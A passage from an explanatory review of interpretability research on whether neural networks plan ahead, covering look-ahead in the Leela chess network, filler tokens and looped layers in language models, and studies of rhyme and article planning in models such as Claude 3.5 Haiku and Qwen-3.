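| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

More than half the total gain comes after layer 11. This fits the finding that attention head L12H12, in layer 12, carries information about a later move back to the first move's square. The middle layers may do more than their ratings suggest, because the readout uses only information that has reached the first move's squares in a form the final layers can interpret.

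In one puzzle with a checkmate on White's second turn, the input alone favoured queen moves and the early layers favoured captures. By layer 9 the network favoured checks, and at layer 12 it favoured a quiet rook move. Only the full network chose the correct knight sacrifice. Across positions, the ranking of moves in the middle layers was almost uncorrelated with the final ranking, so the network does not seem to pick a good move early and gradually become more confident in it.

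Leela sometimes ranks the winning move first in a middle or late layer but then plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened, using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues except that Leela didn't have to solve the puzzle. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3% of them.

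A middle layer might have found the winning move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and removing the same single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. So the information about the later move was present and still supported the winning move, even though the network chose a different one.

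The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They used formulas from an older version of Stockfish for concepts such as king safety and threats, and found that the moves favoured by later layers were safer on average. They then shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions and raised the success rate on 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, while random shifts helped far less.

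However, with the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than restore earlier solutions. Puzzles often reward aggressive moves, so part of the benefit may come from making the network play more aggressively. The preference for safety probably contributes to the lost solutions, but nobody has traced how the final layers apply it.

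*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026) studied a network that receives a player's skill level as an input. Raising that input while keeping every weight fixed moved some of the computation into deeper layers. The paper compares this with a finding that stronger human players plan further ahead, but a deeper layer does not necessarily represent a later move.

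### Comparison between candidate lines

Jenner uses the term "look-ahead" because the 2024 experiments followed a single line of play in each puzzle. A network could examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if it looks bad, without comparing it with another line. It could also start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but the paper does not test this.

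He told Filan about an unpublished trial on a few positions in which either of two first moves would start a winning attack. When the team intervened on one of the moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation fell by more than the separate effects would suggest. A player who values a position by its best available line would show this pattern, because losing one of two winning lines doesn't change the position's value. The team never ran a systematic experiment because suitable positions were hard to find automatically.

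Cruz searched more than four million puzzles and found about 600 positions suitable for a related test. In each position, Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each move began a line (A or B) with a predictable reply and third move. Patching the landing square of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A, and patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect.

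The first effect is almost inevitable, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 100%. Suppose that A and B each have 45% and the other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and changes nothing else, A's probability becomes

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45e⁻¹ + 0.10) ≈ 63%.

A gains even though the network has not re-evaluated it. The effect of B's third move is more informative because it means B's score depends on a later part of B's line. Cruz also found that L12H12 carries information back along each line separately. The network therefore seems to keep parts of two lines active in the same pass, with each line affecting the score of its own first move.

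This counts as search if the later squares carry a prediction of how well each line turns out. If they only signal that a familiar pattern is present, then two patterns are competing and the network isn't searching. Cruz's results fit both accounts, and the published plots use small groups of puzzles, of 36 to 111 positions each.

Leela may also process several moves in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of the network's layers with simpler components that are easier to interpret, and report "parallel reasoning behavior" on three measures. They relate this behavior to the design of the network's output, which scores every move separately. Processing moves in parallel would let the network compare them, but it does not require the network to work out what each move leads to.

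Leela's final choice can differ sharply from the move that such a comparison would favor. In 97.0% of the puzzles where Sandmann and colleagues found lost solutions, Leela's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move Leela chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the two estimates would almost always have corrected the mistake, and Leela's outer search did recover the winning moves when it had enough simulations.

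## Extra thinking time for language models that write no reasoning

Like Leela's network, most language models are transformers that run through their layers once for each output. A language model's output is a token (a word or part of a word), which the model reads back before producing the next. It can therefore write down intermediate steps and build on them, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that written reasoning raised a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on algebra word problems from 28% to 43%.

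Writing out its reasoning gives a language model more time, but a model that plans in writing may do little planning inside the network. The extra-thinking-time test is meant to detect computation that leaves no written record, so researchers have to stop the model from writing its reasoning and add computation another way. They have either placed meaningless tokens before the answer or run some of the model's layers repeatedly.

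### More positions, but no more layers

Filler tokens are tokens without relevant content, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between the question and the answer. Each layer of a transformer computes a list of activations for every token in the input. If a question has K tokens and an experimenter adds M dots, each layer computes K + M lists instead of K. The model can use the extra lists to do more work in parallel.

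The dots do not give it more steps in sequence. Let h(i, l) be the activations at position i after layer l. Each layer draws on the same position and earlier ones in the layer below:

h(i, l) = F_l(h(1, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1)).

Each application of F moves up one layer, so with L layers no chain of computation can be longer than L steps, however many dots there are. A result from the top layer cannot return to the bottom, because the next input is another dot whatever the model has computed. In written reasoning, the token the model produces at the top becomes the next input at the bottom, so the computation can continue through all the layers again. Thinking steps also lengthen the chain of computation in a recurrent network.

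| Network | Extra time | Longest sequence before the answer or first move |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 60 layers | None | 60 layers |
| Transformer with 60 layers | 100 filler tokens | 60 layers |
| Transformer with 60 layers | 100 tokens of written reasoning | Up to 6,060 layers |
| DRC(3,3) | Ten thinking steps | 99 module applications, up from 9 |

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) relates this limit to complexity theory. Even with many filler tokens, a transformer can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Computer scientists believe this class excludes some basic problems, such as deciding whether two points in an arbitrary graph are connected. Written reasoning can let a transformer solve problems outside this class. In planning, filler could therefore help a model examine many possible moves in parallel,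 but not follow one line of moves further than its layers allow.

### Null results and trained pauses

Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's written reasoning with dots. For each question, they tried different numbers of dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of reasoning the model had written. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and it fell slightly on some. Seven of the benchmarks could not have revealed much, because even written reasoning changed accuracy on them by less than five percentage points. Written reasoning made a larger difference on the eighth, a set of algebra problems, but dots did not help there either. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

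These models had not been trained to use filler. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, inserted a special pause token at random places in their models' training text, then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. A model with a billion parameters did better than an ordinarily trained one on eight of the tasks. It gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer has to be found in a passage, and 8 on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the researchers introduced pauses only during fine-tuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and performance on GSM8K got worse.

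Most of the benefit came from the delay before the answer rather than from pretraining with pauses. When Goyal and colleagues kept the pauses in pretraining but left them out of fine-tuning and testing, they found clear gains on only two tasks. But the benefit was largest for finding answers in a text, which requires no plan.

Pfau and colleagues designed a task whose work can be divided among many positions and done in parallel. In 3SUM, a model receives a list of short strings of digits and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three strings give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both sums leave 0 when the carry is dropped. A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs, and the model can use each filler dot to add a different pair. The next layer can then check all the sums at once for a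 matching third string.

On lists of this length, a small four-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without dots it reached 66%, which was close to guessing, even with five times as many passes through its training data. But the transformer learned to use the dots only from examples that wrote out the sums of the pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, with lists of 14, it did no better than a model without them. In eight of nine runs, it also failed to learn to use dots from examples in which later steps depended on earlier results. This fits the theory, since a model cannot use dots to carry out a long series of dependent steps.

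### Gains in ordinary language models

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent language models can benefit from filler tokens without special training, and that repeating the question can also help. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites one of the larger gains from his 2025 and 2026 work. Adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require a chain of three facts.

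Repeating the question adds positions and also gives the model more context for each word. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so it processes the start of a question without using the end. When it processes a second copy, it can use the whole question from the first word. Pfau and colleagues built a task around this difficulty by placing the key to a scrambled list after the list. Filler that repeated the list raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%. A gain from repetition may therefore mean only that the model processed the question better.

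Two studies from July 2026 tested filler on a wider range of models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, with ten worked examples in the prompt. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public, on four kinds of question. The table shows some of the results.

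| Study | Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
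| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Adding a number to a recalled fact | 54% | 72% |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | Adding two recalled facts | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |

The benefit depends on the model and the task. GLM-5 showed no significant gain in arithmetic or multiplication, while GPT-5.5 already solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems without filler, so it could barely improve. Baherwani and colleagues measured their largest gain, 30 percentage points, with Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. That figure is less certain because they could not themselves insert the filler into the model's answers, which may have affected which answers they counted.

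Some gains from filler do not come from thinking about the question. In one multiplication experiment with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from reading any earlier text, including the question, and the benefit remained. They suggest that the filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention. Similarly, extra ticks might help the DRC simply because its memory needs time to settle.

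### What the filler positions contain

Brauer and colleagues found better evidence of useful computation in their own tasks. Filler placed before the question, where its positions could not attend to the question, did not help. They then applied the logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues had used on Leela, to the positions of the dots. In questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were still present but the sum was missing.

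To test whether the model used this information, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored activations for the dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carried information that affected the answer, although the model evidently relied on other positions as well.

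To solve the system of equations, the model has to use the given value of one variable to compute a second, and then use the second to compute the answer. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as they did without filler, but spread across more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. We would expect this pattern if dots let the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Filler can still double accuracy on such a task, because the whole chain is short enough to fit within the model's layers.

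Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model could also use filler to search among several possible answers. When they trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning with filler, it became more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right, but improved little on single attempts. They point out that more varied answers alone would produce the same pattern. These arithmetic and recall tasks also give the model no actions to choose between, so a gain shows that the model can use hidden computation, but doesn't show that it plans.

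### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model whose middle layers can run any number of times before each token. The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and three parts: P prepares the input x, R is the repeated block, and C turns the result into probabilities for the next token. With r loops, the model computes

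e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r),

starting from a random state s_0. P and C have two layers each and R has four, so the input passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. With 32 loops, this comes to 132.

These loops are much closer to the DRC's thinking steps than filler tokens are, because the same weights process the same input again and each loop continues from the result of the last. But Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, averaging about 32, whereas the DRC was never trained with forced waits. Loops also take longer to run than filler tokens. Each loop can't start until the previous one finishes, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes, while a transformer can process a fixed row of dots all at once.

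Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn did better on reasoning benchmarks with more loops, and that it benefited from more loops on GSM8K than on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on GSM8K, requiring it to answer without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy was 3.11% with 4 loops and 4.93% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. Letting the model write its reasoning helped much more, raising accuracy to 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under more flexible marking.

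Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside the loops. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should represent 6 before it represents 7. In 67 simple problems that Huginn had solved, the intermediate and final results became prominent at about the same time, with the final result slightly ahead. This is evidence against a clear sequence of steps, but it isn't strong, because the readouts depended heavily on the layer and the method. At one layer, one method produced unrelated words and another produced relevant numbers. The model might also store its intermediate results in a form that neither method can read.

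*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that in many looped models each repeated layer settles into its own fixed state. Each loop also goes through stages similar to those of an ordinary feed-forward model. Once the layers have settled, further loops change little, which may explain why Huginn stopped improving. Settling does not rule out planning, because a map of distances to a goal also stops changing once every distance is correct.

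### How many steps ahead a model can plan

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task that requires a model to look ahead. The model receives a graph in which several branches of equal length lead from a starting point, and must name the first step towards a given target. The graph below has three branches with three steps each.

```
S → A → B → C
S → D → E → F
S → G → H → I
```

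If the target is F, the answer is D. The model can't identify the correct answer from A, D and G alone, so it has to connect F to D through E. The researchers could make the task deeper by lengthening the branches. They left out two-step branches because the model could solve those by naming the point next to the target.

Xu and colleagues counted a model as able to handle a depth if its accuracy was detectably above chance for at least one of five branch counts, ranging from 2 to 10. The figures below therefore give the greatest depth at which each model showed some ability, though its performance at that depth may be far from reliable.

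| Model | Conditions | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on one depth at a time | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on one depth at a time | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | A few examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning, reasoning switched off | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models | Tested on greater depths than they had trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out each step | Written reasoning allowed | 20, the deepest tested |

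The limit seems to depend mainly on which procedures the models learn in training. Language models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models that had learned from shorter problems could solve some of these. Training rewarded only correct final answers, so a model that had learned most of the procedure got no reward for it. This is the problem raised earlier, that training may not be able to reach a search procedure through small improvements.

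Training on easier problems can provide the missing stages. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. In their own tests, the small transformer reached a depth of six on graphs with two branches when they first taught it to write the steps and then gradually removed them. A ceiling of three, five or seven steps is therefore specific to the model and training method.

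Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it usually traced the path backward from the target to the start, somewhat like the paths that grow backward from targets in the DRC. Larger models' mistakes fit this account. On deeper graphs, 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors named a point on the correct branch but too far along it, as if the model had stopped tracing before it reached the first step.

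This is stronger evidence of planning than a gain in arithmetic, because the model has to choose a first move according to where it leads. But Xu and colleagues did not vary thinking time by adding filler or loops, so their results show how far ahead the models could look but not whether extra time would extend that distance. The task also has only one route to the target, so a model can trace it without comparing alternatives. A test for search would need a graph with several routes of different lengths to the target, where the shortest begins with a step that no simpler rule would pick.

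## Whether language models choose words in advance

In the graph task of Xu and colleagues, a model had to choose its first step according to where that step would lead. Writers sometimes have to choose a word to suit one that comes later. A writer who wants to call someone an accountant has to write "an" before the noun, and a poet who wants to end a line with "rabbit" has to choose the earlier words so that "rabbit" makes sense there. A language model might already represent the later word while it produces the earlier ones, or it might choose the later word only when it reaches that position.

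Researchers can often predict later words from a model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model has chosen those words in advance. Information that helps predict the next word often helps predict later ones too. For example, a model partway through a recipe probably represents, in some form, that the text is a recipe. A probe could use this information to guess that "oven" will appear soon, even if the model computed it only to predict the next word.

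### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, a model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs case, the model computes something to predict the next token, and later positions happen to need it too.

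Ordinary training encourages both. Let ℓ_j be the error of the prediction at position j, and let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at position i. The weights are the same at every position, but labelling each use separately shows what training does. It changes the weights according to the sum

Σ ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i, over all i ≤ j.

The gradient terms with i = j adjust the computation at position i to improve that position's own prediction, while those with i < j adjust it to improve the prediction at a later position j. Wu and colleagues removed the terms with i < j and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still use earlier activations, but training never adjusts an earlier computation to benefit a later token. If it predicts as well as an ordinary model, the features computed for each position's own prediction are enough for later predictions too.

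To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built an artificial task. At each position n, a two-layer transformer received a random number x_n and a switch. With the switch off, it had to output x_n. With the switch on, it had to output

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10}).

A network this small can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the switch comes on. The ordinarily trained network did this. Its error was 0.096 even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gives any given sine about a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A myopic network had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

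Myopic training did much less harm on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch and measured their average prediction error.

| Model | Error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 3.28 |
| Myopic GPT-2 | 3.40 |
| GPT-2 that can use only the current token | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's error by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 94% of that reduction. The remaining gap of 0.12 means the myopic model typically gives the correct token a probability about 11% lower, since e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.89. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict only the present token, using a frozen ordinary GPT-2's representations of earlier tokens. Its error was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's prediction of the present one by almost nothing.

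The gap grew with model size in a repeat of the comparison on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is to undo earlier training.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation, in Gemma 2. Linear probes that predicted tokens further ahead relied more on features that served the present prediction than on pre-cached features. But the probes worked on general text, where most words need no preparation, and averaging over such text could obscure planning in the few places where it helps. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that results depended on the task. The computation before the first output was informative mainly about the next few tokens in models trained on an artificial grammar,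 but remained informative about tokens much further ahead in models trained to find paths.

Breadcrumbs also do not rule out planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that computes "accountant" can immediately use it to predict "an". Myopic training would therefore reward that computation too, even though the model chooses the article to suit a later word. The myopia gap measures how much computation a model devotes to later predictions, but not whether it has chosen a later word in advance and is working towards it.

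### Reading a story before the model writes it

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025) trained probes to predict features of a model's story from its activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything, and took the probes' success as evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) objects that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always repeats one token or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though neither behavior requires a plan.

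Hanna and Ameisen repeated a version of the story experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. They then used a small probe to predict which of four common animals the model would choose, based on the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer, where 1 is perfect.

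Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the model used this information, using activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues had with Leela. They replaced all the activations at the last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original one. This is good evidence that the last token does not determine the choice, but the model still had access to the rest of the original prompt, which may point to the same animal. Hanna and Ameisen add that little in the sentences would need to be planned around a particular animal. For example, one described a "small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many animals.

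The probes in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) give clearer evidence that models treat some later words differently from others. On general text, the probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In rhyming couplets, probes at the line break did far better at predicting the second rhyme word, which comes about eight tokens later on average. However, the line break may only hold a copy of the word that ends the first line, in which case a probe that finds "fright" there could guess "night" before the model has chosen a rhyme.

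### Candidate rhymes at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for a representation of the chosen word itself in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of Haiku's neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as a particular word. They could then trace which active features contributed to an output.

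The first line of the "grab it" couplet described someone who saw a carrot, and Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which contributed to the final word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the topic jointly promoting "rabbit" at the end of the line.

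The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" by promoting features that are active before comparisons. A comparison is an easy way to bring an animal into a line about hunger. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped both the rabbit and the comparison, and described the hunger as "a powerful habit". The researchers could also steer the line towards "green" by activating a feature from another poem at the line break. Activating it at other tokens had no effect.

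Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its next line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The 70% is based only on final words, so it can include lines that did not lead up to the injected word. In a verse about a bot named Claude, Haiku wrote "tried to be helpful and green", and nothing before "green" prepares for it.

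The tracing is limited because the replacement model reproduces Haiku's activations only approximately and copies its attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. They therefore treat a traced circuit as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in Haiku itself. The evidence that activity at the line break can steer the line comes from those tests, so it does not depend on the replacement model being complete.

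How often Haiku plans is less certain. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word. Injecting a word shows that Haiku can write towards it, but it doesn't show that Haiku usually chooses a word so early.

### Holding a word and working towards it

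Hanna and Ameisen, one of whom also worked on the Haiku study, propose two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the later one fit.

A model can meet only the forward condition. After "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city later. But the next word, "is", would be the same for any capital. Unless the representation of "Austin" helps to produce "is", the model has retrieved the answer in advance without using it to choose the word that comes before it.

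Hanna and Ameisen ran a simple test of both conditions using 458 descriptions of people and things, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they counted the two groups separately. They tested Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a 32-billion version in some of the behavioural tests. The two smallest always chose "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases improved steadily in the middle sizes and first exceeded 80% at 14 billion parameters.

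In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and these fed into features that promote "an". The researchers tested whether the "accountant" features mattered by setting them to zero in cases the model had answered correctly, which made "an" less likely. Where the model had wrongly preferred "a", they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The changes had almost no effect when "a" was correct, presumably because the model produces the more common article by default.

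A rival explanation is that "an accountant" works like one long word, so a model that writes "an" has simply started writing it. Hanna and Ameisen respond with another task, in which the model completes text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The verb should be "is" because the answer is 1, and "is 1 dog" is not plausibly a single word. Small models often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could evidently do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb.

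The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had the same kind of planning features as the 14-billion one, but far fewer of these features were active when the models failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. Planning therefore seems to develop gradually as models get larger. It also varies with the task. On a Spanish version, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", even the largest models got no more than 60% of the "la" cases right.

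In all these tasks, the planned word is only a word or so away. Rhyming couplets require more distance, and there the evidence conflicts.

### Two tests of backward planning in couplets

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on couplets as follows.

1. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and activated the features for the sound of another couplet.
2. They let the model write the second line. With 8 to 14 billion parameters, it ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without any intervention, the 14-billion model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.
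3. They removed the last word from this steered line, and also from the line that the model had written without steering.
4. With the steering still on, they had the model supply the missing last word in both lines.

If the steered line had led towards the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often there, but it did so about equally often in both lines. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but not in a way that clearly favoured the new ending. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan the rhyme forward but show no strong backward planning.

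Their tracing suggests that a model can rhyme this way by starting the second line with little preparation and retrieving the rhyme sound near the end. Features that detect the approaching end of the line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. When the researchers amplified these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

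In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took its average activations on first lines with the new rhyme, subtracted its average on first lines with the old rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then ended the second line on the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

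To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model complete the remaining fragment, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Without the first line, only the words in the fragment could favour a particular rhyme. In all 23 models, the completions had the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance. After steering, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original one had without steering. Maar and colleagues also found that steering a model towards a different answer to a question changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

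Both studies tested Qwen-3 models, so differences between models cannot explain the whole disagreement, but the tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues test whether the words of a line make a rhyme more likely when the model has no other clue. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the steered line makes the new rhyme more likely than the original line does, while the steering already supplies that rhyme. In their test, the steering could hide a modest contribution from the words.

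The two kinds of steering may also carry different information. Lines ending in "-ight" often mention night or light, so an average over such lines may contain their subject as well as their sound. A model steered towards this average might write about light, which would favour an "-ight" ending even if it had not chosen the rhyme in advance. Hanna and Ameisen selected features by sound, which should reduce this effect.

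The two sets of results are compatible if models prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme information into the second line. Across four couplets, changing these heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering, but the heads influenced word choice mainly near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found occasional features that prepare a short phrase, such as a "night" feature active before "in the night". When they activated such features in ordinary prose, even the 14-billion-parameter model used the word in a coherent sentence adapted to it only about 10% of the time.

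### The word to rhyme with, or a plan for the rhyme

Most models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but this is weak evidence of planning. Making a model's representation at "fright" resemble "fear" in effect changes the prompt, so the model should rhyme with "fear" whether it chooses its rhyme word immediately or at the end of the next line. Steering at the line break is more informative because that token has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier tokens.

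Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While the model continued the "fright" line, they replaced its activations at one token with those from the "fear" line. In a successful case, the model rhymed with "fear" instead, writing "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer.

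| Model | Change at the last word | Change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, changes at the last word affected the rhyme in the early layers, and from around layer 30 changes at the line break did so instead. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. In the other large models, the probes could detect the rhyme at the line break, but changing it there made almost no difference to what the models wrote.

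These percentages come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 samples each. For the best single layer in Gemma-3-27B, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. The small sample can't explain the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models, which is too large. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B. It worked well in Gemma-2-9B too, which Ma and Rui did not test, so size alone does not determine where a model stores the rhyme.

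Even in Gemma-3-27B, the result doesn't show that the model has chosen a word by the line break. The model may have moved only the sound there, which leaves many words that could end the next line. The Haiku experiments are more specific, since Lindsey and colleagues found and changed features for individual words. But few outsiders can check them, because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights.

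### Planning in one place and improvising in another

Nainani and colleagues used criteria much like those of Hanna and Ameisen to distinguish planning from improvisation. They counted a model as improvising if a representation of the later word appeared only immediately before that word, as happened with Gemma-2-2B's version of the couplet.

The same small model did plan in some programming problems, but it switched between planning and improvising on similar problems and even from one token to the next. A single prompt is therefore not enough to classify a model as a planner or an improviser. Nainani and colleagues also compared the model before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, and found that tuning refined planning that was already present.

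Hanna and Ameisen doubt that models have one general planning mechanism. The features that connect "accountant" with "an" differ from those that handle rhymes, and Maar and colleagues found that models use different attention heads for questions and couplets. A model may learn each kind of preparation separately, if that kind is common enough in training to justify the capacity it uses.

Pretraining may also reduce a language model's need to plan. The model predicts each token of an existing text, so its mistakes don't change the text it sees next. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", and the model predicts the noun from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

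### Whether a target word is a plan

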